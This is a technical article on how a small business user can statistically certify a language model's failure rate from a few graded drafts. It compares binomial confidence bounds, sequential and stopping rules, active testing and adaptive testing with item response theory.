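The other recommended formula is Bayesian. With a uniform prior, which treats every failure rate as equally plausible before the test, the failure rate after *k* failures in *n* cases has a Beta(*k* + 1, *n* − *k* + 1) distribution. The upper bound is the value that the failure rate stays below with 95% probability, and it is close to the exact bound. Thulin (2013), in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, points out that the exact limits are uniform-prior limits with slightly less data. For an upper bound on the failure rate, the difference is one good draft, so the exact formula gives the same bound for 30 clean drafts as the uniform prior gives for 29. Hariri,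 Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, also use a uniform prior to compare models, and prove that it ranks them in the same order as their plain average scores. It also gives an interval around each score.

Bowyer and colleagues tested these replacements on the same simulated data they had used to show the flaws in the textbook error bar. Wilson and uniform-prior intervals had about the right coverage at every sample size, even with three questions, while the exact intervals were wider than necessary. They therefore recommend Wilson or the uniform prior. However, the uniform-prior intervals were guaranteed to have the right average coverage in this test, because a Bayesian interval does whenever its prior matches how the true values arise, and the simulation drew the true accuracies evenly between 0 and 1, as the uniform prior assumes. When they tried accuracies concentrated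 near 17%, 50% and 83%, the uniform-prior intervals were somewhat too wide on small samples.

The second study, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026), covers small samples in more detail. It introduces evalstats, free software that chooses a statistical method to suit the data, based on simulations. For pass-or-fail data, the simulations covered twelve true pass rates between 2% and 98% and samples of up to 100 cases, with 2,000 simulated tests for each combination. The 95% Wilson intervals contained the true rate 95.3% of the time on average and 90.8% in the worst combination. Exact intervals contained it 97.6% of the time on average and 95.0% at worst, but were about 10% wider. Arawjo chose Wilson as the default.

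The same simulations give strong reason to avoid the bootstrap, a popular method that estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data. Its 95% intervals contained the true pass rate only 82.5% of the time on average, and 16.6% in the worst combination. When every test case passes, every resample also contains only passes, so the interval has zero width, just like the textbook error bar.

evalstats reports no statistics at all below 15 cases. Arawjo describes this floor as a cut-off loosely informed by the simulations, in which false positives were hardest to control at 15 cases without losing the ability to detect real differences. The exact bound needs no such floor, since its guarantee holds even for three cases, but with so few it is useless. Three clean drafts put it at 63%, and fifteen put it at 18%, just enough for a tolerance of 20%. By contrast, *Computer Use at the Edge of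 the Statistical Precipice* (2026), which deals with software agents that operate a computer, recommends the Wilson interval for as few as three runs. The one-sided Wilson bound after three clean runs is 47%, but an agent that fails 47% of the time would produce three clean runs with a probability of nearly 15%.

### Testing Wilson as a certificate

The gap shrinks with more cases but doesn't disappear. After 30 clean drafts, the one-sided Wilson bound on the failure rate is 8.3%. A model that fails 8.3% of the time would produce 30 clean drafts with probability 0.917³⁰, or 7.5%, whereas a true 95% bound would require this probability to be at most 5%.

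The table compares four formulas. The mid-*p* method, which many statisticians recommend, works like the exact method but counts only half the probability of the observed result. The last two columns give the smallest number of test cases, all passed, that meets a 10% tolerance under each formula, and the probability that a model failing on exactly 10% of tasks passes them all.

| Formula | Bound after 0, 1 and 2 failures in 30 | Clean drafts needed | False-pass risk at the tolerance |
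|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 9.5%, 14.9%, 19.5% | 29 | 4.7% |
| Uniform prior | 9.2%, 14.4%, 18.9% | 28 | 5.2% |
| Wilson, one-sided | 8.3%, 13.6%, 18.3% | 25 | 7.2% |
| Mid-*p* | 7.4%, 13.0%, 17.8% | 22 | 9.8% |

The approximate formulas need fewer drafts but accept more bad models. The increase is negligible for the uniform prior. Wilson raises the risk to nearly one and a half times the 5% she agreed to. Mid-*p* doubles it to 10%, because it counts only half the probability of a clean run when setting the bound. As the number of cases grows, the probability of a clean run at the Wilson bound falls towards e^(−2.71), or 6.7%, so even large samples don't bring it down to 5%.

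If the bookkeeper had graded 30 drafts and compared the result with 10%, the choice of formula would have made no difference. Under all four, she could certify the model if no drafts failed, but not if one did. The choice matters if she uses the formula to decide how many drafts to grade, or if she tells a business partner that the failure rate is "below 8.3%".

### Why average coverage hides the shortfall

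The simulations by Bowyer and colleagues and by Arawjo correctly measure Wilson's average coverage over many true rates, but coverage varies a great deal from one true rate to the next. *Locally correct confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (Garthwaite, Moustafa and Elfadaly, 2021) plots coverage for one-sided bounds, and the line is a sawtooth. With 30 cases there are only 31 possible results, and so 31 possible bounds. Each time the true failure rate passes the bound for one of these results, that bound no longer covers it, and coverage drops at once by the probability of that result.

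With 30 drafts, the coverage of the one-sided Wilson bound follows a sawtooth pattern as the true failure rate changes. Below a true rate of 8.3%, the bound is never wrong, because no result gives a lower one. Just above 8.3%, a run with no failures gives a bound that is too low, and coverage drops from 100% to 92.5%. It then climbs to 98.8% as the true rate approaches 13.6%, the bound after one failure, and drops again to 93%. Between the two drops, coverage averages 96.5%, so the formula is slightly cautious on average over that range.

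A user who plans her test gets lower coverage than the average. She chooses the smallest number of drafts that can bring the bound down to her tolerance, which puts the tolerance at a low point on the coverage curve. With the Wilson method and a tolerance of 10%, 24 drafts with no failures give a bound of 10.1%, and 25 give 9.8%. She therefore chooses 25, and a model that fails on exactly 10% of drafts passes her test 7.2% of the time.

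Two-sided coverage also hides how often an interval gives a false pass, because it combines two kinds of miss. The upper end can be too low or the lower end too high, and only the first is a false pass. According to Garthwaite and colleagues, Wilson's upper limits are a little cautious for small true rates and too optimistic for rates near 1, and its lower limits do the reverse. The errors partly cancel in the two-sided plots that most papers show.

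The mixing can also make a formula look bad because of harmless misses. After one failure in ten cases, the two-sided 95% uniform-prior interval for the failure rate runs from 2.3% to 41%. If the true rate is 2%, the interval misses it whenever the ten cases include at least one failure. This happens 18% of the time, so coverage is only 82%. But these misses all overestimate the failure rate, so they can't lead to a false pass.

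Earlier comparisons sometimes separated the two kinds of error but then averaged each over all true rates. *Two-sided confidence interval of a binomial proportion* (2021) notes this about an influential comparison by the statistician Robert Newcombe. It also finds that the textbook error bar needs more than 40 successes and more than 40 failures to keep both kinds of error under control, while textbooks ask for five or ten of each. A model that fails on 10% of tasks would need over 400 cases to produce that many failures.

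Opinions differ on whether to judge a formula by its average or its lowest coverage. Thulin reports the argument for the average, which is that the lowest coverage tends to occur for true rates close to 0 or 1, where few researchers work, and that other widely used statistical methods are also only right on average. A person who publishes many intervals for different quantities will be right about as often as promised. The argument for the lowest is that being overconfident is worse than being too cautious, and that the guarantee requires little extra here. A count of failures in random draws really does follow the binomial distribution, whereas most statistical models are only rough descriptions, so even exact calculations from them give rough results.

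For a certificate, the second argument seems clearly better to me in one respect, whichever side is right about statistics in general. The bookkeeper's failure rates are close to 0, where the defenders of the average concede that coverage is worst.

The exact one-sided bound is only slightly more conservative than good approximate bounds. Thulin calculates that it lies on average about 1/(2*n) further from the true rate, which is 1.7 percentage points for 30 cases. At a tolerance of 10%, the bookkeeper needs four more clean drafts with the exact formula than with the Wilson bound.

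At low failure rates, the coverage of the one-sided Wilson upper bound falls two or three percentage points short of the nominal level. Thulin leaves the bound out of the comparison because of its very poor performance, which is too harsh a judgment for reliable models. Coverage can drop to about 80% near a failure rate of 99%, but nobody would try to certify a model that fails that often. The Wilson bound remains a good choice for error bars on a chart, but the exact bound is safer for deciding whether a model meets a fixed limit and is just as easy to compute.

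### Grading a few more after a failure

Suppose the bookkeeper plans to pass the model if 29 drafts are all clean, but the twelfth contains a wrong deadline. She knows from the table that one failure in 46 drafts is also a pass, so she keeps grading until she reaches 46 and finds no more failures. Each plan on its own has a false-pass risk below 5%, but she has given the model two chances to pass.

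A model that fails on exactly 10% of tasks passes the first time with probability 0.9²⁹, or 4.7%. It passes the second time if exactly one of the first 29 drafts fails and the next 17 are all good:

$$29 \times 0.1 \times 0.9^{28} \times 0.9^{17} = 2.5\%$$

Together, these give her a 7.2% risk of certifying a model that fails at exactly her tolerance. If she also allows an extension to 61 drafts with two failures, the risk rises to 9.0%. If she kept extending the test indefinitely, she would eventually certify any such model. Discarding the failed test and starting again with 29 new drafts is no better, since two attempts at 4.7% each give a combined risk of 9.2%. Trying several models until one passes raises the risk in the same way.

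A Bayesian calculation gives the same result whether she planned on 46 drafts from the start or extended the test after planning to stop at 29. With a uniform prior, one failure in 46 drafts gives a 95.6% probability that the failure rate is at most 10%. That probability is right on average if failure rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, but it doesn't limit how often a model with a 10% failure rate passes the test.

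Hariri and colleagues suggest adding trials to a language model test until the intervals are as narrow as the tester specified beforehand. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, describes optstop, a program from the UK AI Security Institute that does this automatically, using 97% Bayesian intervals by default. In nine trial settings, each with about 2,000 planned outputs, it would have made 57% to 97% of the outputs unnecessary, and the average score changed by only 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1.

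These savings don't carry over to the bookkeeper. In the three settings with pass-or-fail grades, optstop still needed more than 300 outputs. It also aims for a precise estimate, whereas she needs to decide whether the failure rate is within her limit, and she can often do that with a wide interval. After 29 clean drafts, the interval for the failure rate runs from 0 to 9.8%, which is narrow enough for her to decide.

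The safeguard in Pilditch's program also won't help her unless she records failures as successes. When the measured success rate is below 1%, the program treats the interval as five times wider than it is, so that testing continues long enough to catch a rare success. This makes sense for someone who wants to know whether a model can ever do something dangerous. In a reliability test, the rare event is a failure, and the program makes no such adjustment when nearly every case succeeds.

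There are valid ways to leave room for a second chance, as long as she chooses one before the first draft:

- She can commit to 46 drafts with at most one failure from the start.
- She can plan two stages and make both a little stricter. If she accepts 33 clean drafts, or else 50 with one failure, the total false-pass risk is 4.98%. A model that fails 2% of the time passes with probability 76%, almost as often as under the 46-draft plan, and she grades at most 39 drafts on average.
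- She can use a sequential test, which allows her to stop at any point.

The statistician Abraham Wald developed sequential tests in the 1940s for inspecting military supplies. The bookkeeper can use a version that starts with a score of 1. She multiplies the score by 0.98/0.90, about 1.089, after every good draft and by 0.02/0.10, or 0.2, after every bad one. Each factor is the probability of that result for a model that fails 2% of the time, divided by its probability for a model that fails 10% of the time. She grants the certificate once the score reaches 20. If the model fails on 10% of tasks or more, the score doesn't grow on average, so it has at most a one-in-twenty chance of ever reaching 20. Because this limit holds however many drafts she tests, she can check the score after each one and continue for as long as she likes.

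The freedom requires some extra drafts. She reaches 20 after 36 drafts if none fails, 56 if one fails and 75 if two fail, compared with 29, 46 and 61 in the fixed plans. Even 36 drafts is too many for someone with time for only 30, but the method suits a user who grades a few outputs every week anyway.

### The log as a finite pool

Suppose the model has drafted one reply to each of the 600 questions in the bookkeeper's log, and she wants to certify that at most 60 of these drafts are bad. Each good draft she grades leaves fewer good ones among the rest, so a long clean run is slightly less likely than with independent draws. If 61 of the 600 drafts are bad, a random selection of 27 is clean with probability 5.2%, and a selection of 28 with probability 4.6%. She therefore needs 28 clean drafts, instead of the 29 needed with independent draws.

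The saving is small because 28 drafts are less than 5% of the pool. Like an opinion poll, the test depends mainly on the number of cases drawn, and the size of the pool matters little unless the sample is a large part of it.

Checking one fewer draft may not help her, because the claim now covers only one set of replies to questions her clients have already asked. She wants to know about the next question, which isn't in the log, and for that she needs all 29 drafts.

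## Choosing which of the user's tasks to grade

When the bookkeeper draws her test questions at random, she spends most of her time grading drafts that were probably correct. Suppose that 480 of her 600 logged questions are routine and 120 are hard, and that the model fails on 1% of the routine ones and 26% of the hard ones. Its overall failure rate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 26% = 6%, which is below her tolerance of 10%. A random draw of 30 contains about 24 routine questions, and the model fails on an average of only 0.24 of them. It seems she would learn more per draft from the hard questions.

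*Active testing* builds on this idea. The tester predicts where a model is likely to fail, grades those outputs more often, and corrects the result for the uneven selection. This can give a good estimate of the failure rate from fewer grades. But a certificate depends on an upper bound on the failure rate, and uneven selection can worsen that bound even when it improves the estimate.

### Counting each draft for the questions it represents

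A sample with too many hard questions overstates the failure rate, as a sample of memorable cases does. If the bookkeeper grades 15 routine and 15 hard drafts, she should expect about four failures, or 13%, more than twice the true rate. *Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) describes the same bias in machine learning generally. The cases a model is least certain about tend to be harder than average, so testing on them overstates its errors.

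Looking for faults and estimating a failure rate are different jobs, but Zhao notes that one set of tests can serve both if the tester reweights the outcomes. Each graded draft has to count for the number of questions it represents:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \in S} \frac{y_i}{\pi_i}$$

Here *N* is the number of questions in the log, *S* is the set of graded ones, *yᵢ* is 1 if draft *i* failed and 0 if it passed, and *πᵢ* is the probability that the draw included question *i*. This is the Horvitz-Thompson estimator. It is unbiased because each question whose draft would fail adds 1/*πᵢ* to the sum with probability *πᵢ*, and so adds 1 on average, however likely she was to select it.

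The sample contains 15 of the 480 routine questions and 15 of the 120 hard ones, so each sampled routine question represents 32 questions and each hard one represents 8. If four drafts for hard questions fail and none for routine questions do, the estimated failure rate is 4 × 8 / 600, or 5.3%.

The formula requires every question to have a known, nonzero probability of being selected, so she has to draw at random within each group. If she picks the 30 most suspicious questions, the other 570 have no chance of selection, and no weighting can correct for that. The weights also make some grades very influential. A single routine draft graded as a failure, even by mistake, adds 5.3 percentage points to the estimate, as much as four failures on hard ones.

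Kossen and colleagues automate the procedure:

1. A cheap *surrogate model* estimates, for every ungraded question, how badly the tested model is likely to do.
2. The tester turns these estimates into selection probabilities, with higher ones for suspicious questions.
3. A random draw picks one question, and the user grades the output.
4. The tester retrains the surrogate with the new grade and repeats the steps until the grading budget runs out.
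5. A weighted average of the grades gives the estimate.

Since each question leaves the pool once it has been drawn, the probabilities change at every step. Let *u*ₘ be the chance that a uniform draw from the remaining questions would have picked the *m*-th graded question, divided by the chance that the question actually had. With *M* graded questions in all, its weight is

$$v_m = 1 + (u_m - 1)\,\frac{N-M}{N-m}$$

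If all the remaining questions have the same chance of being picked at every step, each *u*ₘ is 1, every weight is 1, and the formula gives the ordinary average. The formula is called LURE, for levelled unbiased risk estimator.

### How many drafts from each group

With fixed groups, the variance of the weighted estimate is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat p) = \sum_h \frac{W_h^2\, \sigma_h^2}{n_h}, \qquad \sigma_h = \sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)}$$

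where *W*ₕ is the group's share of the log, *p*ₕ its failure rate and *n*ₕ the number of drafts graded from it. The statistician Jerzy Neyman worked out in 1934 how to make this as small as possible for a given total: choose *n*ₕ in proportion to *W*ₕ*σ*ₕ. Large groups get more drafts, and so do groups with unpredictable outcomes.

The routine questions have a *σ* of 0.099 and the hard ones 0.439, but *Wσ* is similar for both, at 0.080 and 0.088. *Neyman allocation* therefore divides 30 drafts almost equally, 14 routine and 16 hard. The standard error of the estimate falls from 4.3 percentage points with a plain random draw to 3.1. She would need to grade about 60 randomly drawn drafts, twice as many, to get the same precision.

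The gain depends on the groups having different failure rates. If the model fails on 6% of both routine and hard tasks, a split of 15 and 15 raises the standard error to 5.1 points, which is worse than ignoring the groups.

She can also put too much weight on the hard questions. Kossen and colleagues recommend drawing cases in proportion to their expected loss, which for pass-or-fail grades is the probability of failure. In the bookkeeper's example, this would select about 4 routine drafts and 26 hard ones, and the standard error would again be 4.3 points. If every question has some chance of failure, drawing with replacement in proportion to that chance gives a pass-or-fail estimate exactly the same variance as a uniform draw. The rule works better for graded losses that the surrogate can predict closely, which much of the research has used.

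### From image classifiers to written answers

Kossen and colleagues tested their method on models such as image classifiers, retraining the surrogate as grades came in. Such retraining takes a lot of computation with a language model. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, showed that a fixed surrogate is enough. They gave a small model a few labelled examples in its prompt and used it to score the pool once. The surrogate could be a tenth of the size of the tested model, and the method still worked without running the tested model on a question before selecting it. Across four text-classification tasks and budgets of 1 to 400 labels, the error of the estimate was typically 25% to 50% lower than with random selection.

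These results don't transfer directly to drafts of replies. Each task had a few fixed answers, such as "positive" and "negative", and the loss measured how much probability the model gave to the right answer rather than simply whether it passed or failed. In one case the method did badly because the data contained wrong labels. Of the 45 examples on which the large model seemed most wrong, 75% were mislabelled. Berrada and colleagues also derived a way to judge from a single run how accurate the estimate is, but it became reliable only after about 100 labels, so with 30 the bookkeeper couldn't tell whether the method was helping her.

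Written answers raise another difficulty, because a model can express the same answer in many ways. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) first tried using LURE with the surrogate's uncertainty about its words. This did no better than uniform sampling on any of four benchmarks, and measuring uncertainty about meaning instead of wording didn't solve the problem. They attribute the failure to the weights. When the surrogate is confident about a question that is difficult for the tested model, the question gets a low selection probability and thus a very large weight, and such mismatches were common.

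They then replaced the individual weights with groups. The surrogate answers each question ten times, and a program counts how many different answers it gave. Questions on which all ten agree form one group, and the others form four groups of increasing disagreement. Grades go to each group in proportion to

$$N_h\left(\sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)} + 0.75\right)$$

where *N*ₕ is the size of the group and *p*ₕ is the average share of the ten answers that agree with the most common one. The square root can't exceed 0.5, so the constant 0.75 dominates, and no group gets more than 1.67 times as many grades per question as another. This is a very cautious form of Neyman allocation. With the bookkeeper's failure rates it would select 22 routine drafts and 8 hard ones.

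With 70 labels, the squared error was up to 28% lower than with uniform sampling, so the typical error was up to about 15% smaller. The next table shows how many labels are needed for equal accuracy.

| Benchmark | Uniform sampling | Liu and colleagues' method | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux (academic subjects) | 200 | 144 | 28.0% |
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 340 | 266 | 21.8% |
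| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 30 | 22 | 26.7% |
| MMBench (questions about images) | 80 | 68 | 15.0% |

The average reduction is 22.9%. The GPQA-Diamond test most resembles the bookkeeper's situation, with 30 tasks to grade and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as the tested model, guided by the much smaller GPT-5.4 Nano. On MMLU-Redux, the method's squared error was 83.7% of that of uniform sampling. An ideal allocation based on the true variances lowered this only to 82.8%, so a larger gain would need better groups.

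All the answers in these experiments could be put in a standard form and checked against a key. Liu and colleagues left out open-ended writing because grading errors would hide the method's own errors. The bookkeeper's drafts are open-ended, so a saving of a fifth to a quarter is an optimistic estimate for her.

In *Generative Active Testing*, Anantha Ramakrishnan, Saeedi and colleagues (2026) got good results with LURE on written question-answering by turning each multiple-choice question into a statement that the model judges true or false. Their best scoring rule cut the estimation error by about 40% across three test sets, but only two of the nine rules they tried had a lower overall error than random selection. Sampling by the model's own uncertainty nearly doubled the error, and the worst rule multiplied it by more than 40. A user who runs only one test can't compare the nine rules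 first.

Two other methods need information the bookkeeper doesn't have. *AcTracer* (Huang, Song and colleagues, 2024) groups questions by the activity inside the model's network, which customers of a commercial service can't see. *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (Wu, Nair and Candès, 2026) reports the largest savings, with up to five times fewer questions than uniform sampling for an equally narrow interval. Its method uses earlier models' results on the same questions to find the informative ones, with data covering more than 4,400 models, but no other model has been graded on the bookkeeper's log.

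Their guarantee is also only approximate for small samples. They mention that after 1,200 labels, a simple interval with an exact guarantee would extend 157 percentage points on either side of the estimate, on a scale 100 points long. That figure comes from a crude formula, and sharper ones may exist, but it illustrates that guaranteeing a bound is much harder than improving an estimate.

### A better estimate and a weaker certificate

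Suppose the bookkeeper grades 15 routine and 15 hard drafts and finds no failures. After 30 clean drafts from a plain random draw, her upper bound would be 9.5%. Let *r* be the failure rate on routine questions and *h* the rate on hard ones. The probability of a clean run is

$$(1-r)^{15}(1-h)^{15}$$

and her upper bound is the largest overall rate, 0.8*r* + 0.2*h*, at which this probability is still at least 5%. Taking the fifteenth root of both sides gives (1 − *r*)(1 − *h*) ≥ 0.819. Failures in either group reduce the chance of a clean run equally, but a percentage point of *r* adds four times as much to the overall rate as a point of *h*. The worst case therefore has all the failures in the routine group, with *h* = 0 and *r* = 18.1%. The overall rate is then 0.8 × 18.1%, or 14.5%, and she gets no certificate.

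A *proportional split*, with 24 routine and 6 hard drafts, avoids this. By the inequality between geometric and arithmetic means,

$$(1-r)^{0.8}(1-h)^{0.2} \le 0.8(1-r) + 0.2(1-h) = 1-p$$

where *p* is the overall failure rate. Raising both sides to the power of 30 gives (1 − *r*)²⁴(1 − *h*)⁶ ≤ (1 − *p*)³⁰. A clean run is therefore never more likely than with 30 plain random draws, and the bound is 9.5%. No other split can improve on this. A model that fails 9.5% of the time in both groups produces a clean run with probability 5% however she divides the 30 drafts.

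The next table compares five ways to choose 30 drafts. The standard errors and the chances of a clean run are calculated from the true failure rates of 1% and 26%, while the bounds hold for any failure rates.

| Drafts graded | Standard error of the estimate | Upper bound after a clean run | Chance of a clean run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 from the whole log | 4.3 points | 9.5% | 16% |
| 24 routine, 6 hard | 3.9 points | 9.5% | 13% |
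| 22 routine, 8 hard | 3.5 points | 10.2% | 7% |
| 15 routine, 15 hard | 3.1 points | 14.5% | 0.9% |
| 4 routine, 26 hard | 4.3 points | 42.2% | below 0.1% |

With an equal split, she almost never sees a clean run even though the model is good enough for her, and a clean run of 30 drafts wouldn't be enough to certify it. If she certified it anyway, her risk of a false pass could be as high as 13.5%, compared with 4.2% for a plain random draw. The worst case is a model that fails on 12.5% of routine questions and on no hard ones. To certify a tolerance of 10% with an equal split, she would need 46 clean drafts instead of the 29 needed with a random draw.

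A weighted estimate can also make her overconfident when some drafts do fail. In the earlier result, four of the hard drafts failed and none of the routine ones did. The estimate is 5.3%, and the textbook formula gives a standard error of 2.3 points and a one-sided 95% bound of 9.1%. This apparent certificate is unreliable because the formula treats the routine group's failure rate as exactly zero, as the textbook error bar does with any perfect score. A model that fails on 18% of routine questions would still produce 15 clean routine drafts one time in twenty, and those failures alone would put the overall rate at 14.5%.

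### What she would have to assume about the groups

The worst case behind the 14.5% is odd, since it has the model failing often on routine questions and never on hard ones. If she is willing to rule such cases out before the test, the bounds change:

| Assumption | Bound with 24 routine, 6 hard | Bound with 15 routine, 15 hard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5% | 14.5% |
| Hard questions fail at least as often as routine ones | 9.5% | 9.5% |
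| Hard questions fail at least five times as often | 9.1% | 5.6% |
| Routine questions fail at most 1% of the time | 8.2% | 4.3% |

Under the mild assumption that hard questions fail at least as often as routine ones, the equal split's bound only matches the proportional split's. For the equal split to give a better bound, she needs a stronger assumption. Her own test can't support one, because 15 clean routine drafts are compatible with a failure rate of up to 18%. To show by herself that routine questions fail at most 1% of the time, she would need 299 clean routine drafts. Results from other bookkeepers could supply such an assumption, but the certificate would then depend on whether her routine questions resemble theirs.

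A cheap surrogate model's estimate of which questions are hard provides even weaker support. Liu and colleagues found that the surrogate's confidence correlated only moderately with the tested model's, and the two differed sharply on many questions. Both models may also rate a question as easy because they share a mistake, such as using last year's tax rate.

### Active testing with the freedom to stop

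Several methods from 2026 combine active selection with bounds that stay valid whenever the tester stops. They extend the sequential test described earlier, in which a score starts at 1, rises with every good draft and earns the certificate at 20. With uneven selection, the score has to use weighted outcomes. After each draft, the tester multiplies it by

$$1 + \lambda\,(0.10 - z)$$

where *z* is 0 for a good draft and the draft's weight for a bad one, and *λ* sets how strongly the score reacts. The weights preserve the earlier guarantee, provided that the score can never fall below zero, so the largest possible weight limits *λ*.

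In a uniform draw every weight is 1 and *λ* can be as high as 1/0.9. A good draft then raises the score by up to 11.1%, and she needs at least 29 clean drafts. If half of the draws come from the routine group, which makes up 80% of the log, a routine failure has a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. The largest *λ* is then 1/1.5, a good draft raises the score by at most 6.7%, and she needs 47. Neglecting the routine questions costs her about as much here as in the fixed plan. (In practice she would choose a smaller *λ* in both cases, because at these limits one failure with the largest weight sends the score to zero for good.)

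Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, observed this effect in simulations with pools of 500 questions. They compared several selection rules, aiming for intervals 5 to 15 percentage points wide and predicting outcomes from simulated results of earlier models. With scores of this kind, a rule designed to gather evidence as fast as possible did much worse than uniform selection, even when it used the true success probabilities, because it gave some questions very small chances of selection. No rule was best everywhere, and uniform selection was competitive in all five of their main scenarios.

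*Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) presents SOLD, a method for deciding whether a new version of a model is better than the old one, worse, or about the same. A language model acting as a judge predicts the outcome for each question. SOLD then gives every question a minimum chance of being selected for grading, which is higher the further the true outcome could fall below the prediction. Neyman allocation sets no such minimum and rarely checks the questions on which the judge is confident. In the hardest simulated case, Neyman allocation needed more labels with a more accurate judge. It needed 1,426 when the judge was right 93.3% of the time and 2,743 when the judge was right 99.9% of the time.

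In simulations where the two versions gave identical answers to 85% of 3,000 questions and the judge was right 99.9% of the time, SOLD reached some decisions with as few as 23 labels, which seems to be within the bookkeeper's budget. The identical answers needed no grading. But when the versions differed on every question, SOLD needed between 128 and 1,535 labels. Most of its saving came from the judge's predictions rather than from the choice of questions. Averaged over all the simulations, uniform selection with the judge needed 1.16 times as many labels as SOLD, and uniform selection without the judge needed 2.45 times as many.

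*CELEUS* (2026) describes a method for estimating a single model's failure rate, which is closer to the bookkeeper's problem. The method fills in the ungraded outcomes with a surrogate's predictions, corrects them with weighted grades, and gives every remaining question at least 40% of the chance it would have under uniform selection. On three large public test sets, it needed a median of 3,156 to 5,840 labels to narrow the interval to 5 percentage points, 54% to 62% fewer than a standard method. A version with uniform selection and no surrogate saved 37% to 46%, so much of the gain didn't come from active selection here either.

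For a claim about future questions, *CELEUS* also adds a margin for the difference between the pool and the work it represents. At the paper's settings, the margin for a log of *N* questions is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln 80}{2N}}$$

which is 6 percentage points for 600 questions and about half a point for the paper's pools of 68,000 to 128,000. If the bookkeeper graded all 600 drafts and none failed, this method would put her upper bound at 6%, while the exact binomial bound would be 0.5%. With a tolerance of 10% and 30 graded drafts, the margin would use up more than half of what she can afford.

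The same paper reports a problem with an older method, Cer-Eval, which sorts questions into groups using the grades as they arrive and then uses the same grades to compute its interval. In a simulated test, its 95% intervals missed the true value 16.1% of the time. The bookkeeper should therefore decide which questions are hard before she grades any of the drafts in her test.

With 30 labels, these methods are unlikely to give her a certificate that a clean run would not. They suit a company that compares model versions every week on thousands of questions. For a single small test, she does best with a plain random draw or a proportional split. The split leaves the bound unchanged and makes the estimate slightly more precise. With 29 drafts, she can take 23 routine and 6 hard ones, and a clean run then gives a bound of 9.8%.

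### A separate search for failures

She can still use her suspicions to choose extra questions, as long as she doesn't count those questions toward the certificate. She first draws the 29 questions for the certificate and sets them aside. She then picks ten hard questions from the rest of the log, by any method she likes, and grades the model's drafts for them. If the model fails on 26% of hard questions, she has a 95% chance of finding at least one failure among the ten.

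She may learn from the failures that the model lacks a tax table or misreads one kind of invoice. She can fix that, which changes the configuration, and then run the certificate test on the 29 questions she set aside. Or she may see that the model isn't nearly good enough and skip the test. Neither choice increases the risk of a false pass, because a certificate still requires 29 clean drafts from questions not used in the search. The ten extra drafts take her over her budget of 30, so the search is most worthwhile when she expects to find something she can fix.

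## Adaptive tests built from previously calibrated questions

Active testing relies on guesses about which of the bookkeeper's questions are hard. Examiners who test people often know how hard their questions are, because thousands of earlier candidates have answered them. Licensing exams for nurses and doctors use these known difficulties to choose suitable questions for each candidate, which shortens the exam. Researchers now test language models in the same way. If a bank of tax and accounting questions has known difficulties and an answer key, a program can mark the model's answers, so the bookkeeper doesn't have to grade them. But she needs to know how often the model fails on her own questions, and this test measures how good it is at the ones in the question bank.

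### Ability, difficulty and information

*Item response theory*, the statistical theory behind these exams, puts test takers and questions on a single scale. A model has an ability *θ*, a question has a difficulty *b*, and the probability of a correct answer depends on the gap between them:

$$P(\theta) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

When ability equals difficulty, the probability of a correct answer is 50%. The discrimination *a* sets how steeply that probability rises with ability. With *a* = 1.5, a model one unit above a question's difficulty answers it correctly 82% of the time, and a model two units above it 95% of the time. A three-parameter version of this two-parameter formula adds a minimum success probability to allow for lucky guesses.

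Examiners estimate *a* and *b* for every question from earlier test takers, usually on a scale where the average ability is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. For a new model, only *θ* is then unknown. How much a question reveals about it is the question's *information*:

$$I(\theta) = \frac{P'(\theta)^2}{P(1-P)} = a^2P(1-P)$$

The numerator measures how quickly the chance of success changes with ability, and the denominator measures the randomness of a single answer. The second form follows because the slope *P′* is *aP*(1 − *P*). Information is highest when the model has an even chance of success. For a question with *a* = 1.5, this maximum is 0.56, but the information falls to 0.10 if the question is two units too easy. Information adds across separate questions, and the standard error of the ability estimate is about 1 divided by the square root of the total.

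An adaptive test repeats a short loop:

1. The program starts with a provisional ability, usually 0.
2. It picks the unused question with the most information at that ability.
3. The model answers and the program marks the answer.
4. The program weights every possible ability by how well it explains all the answers so far, and takes the average as the new estimate.
5. It stops if the standard error is small enough, and otherwise returns to step 2.

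An adaptive test soon gives a strong model hard questions and a weak model easy ones, so each fails about half of its questions. Twenty well-matched questions with *a* = 1.5 provide 20 × 0.5625 = 11.25 units of information, which gives a standard error of 0.30.

### Recent adaptive tests of language models

Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used a bank of 2,815 multiple-choice questions from a Chinese national exam, calibrated on more than 40,000 medical students. They gave 38 models the full bank and an adaptive test that stopped when the standard error of the ability estimate reached about 0.3. The adaptive test needed 37 questions on average, 98.7% fewer than the full bank. Its ability estimates correlated at 0.988 with those from the full bank, with a typical error of 0.15.

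Most of that saving comes from accepting a less precise result. In the paper's simulations, the test needed 89 randomly chosen questions to reach the same standard error as 58 adaptively chosen ones, so adaptive selection saved about a third of the questions. The paper also reports that the adaptive test put all 38 models in the same order as the full bank. That is surprisingly good, since some neighbouring models differ by only 0.01 on the full bank.

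Errors in the ability estimates for the best models matter most to someone who wants a low failure rate. The hardest question in the bank has a difficulty of 1.44, while the strongest model, OpenAI's o1, has an ability of 2.25. No question was well matched to o1, so its test took 73 questions, and it still got 90% of them right. For each of the eight strongest models, the adaptive test gave a higher ability estimate than the full bank did, by 0.17 on average. For one of them, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, the adaptive estimate gives a failure rate of about 10% under the two-parameter formula with the bank's average difficulty and discrimination, but the model failed 12.5% of the bank.

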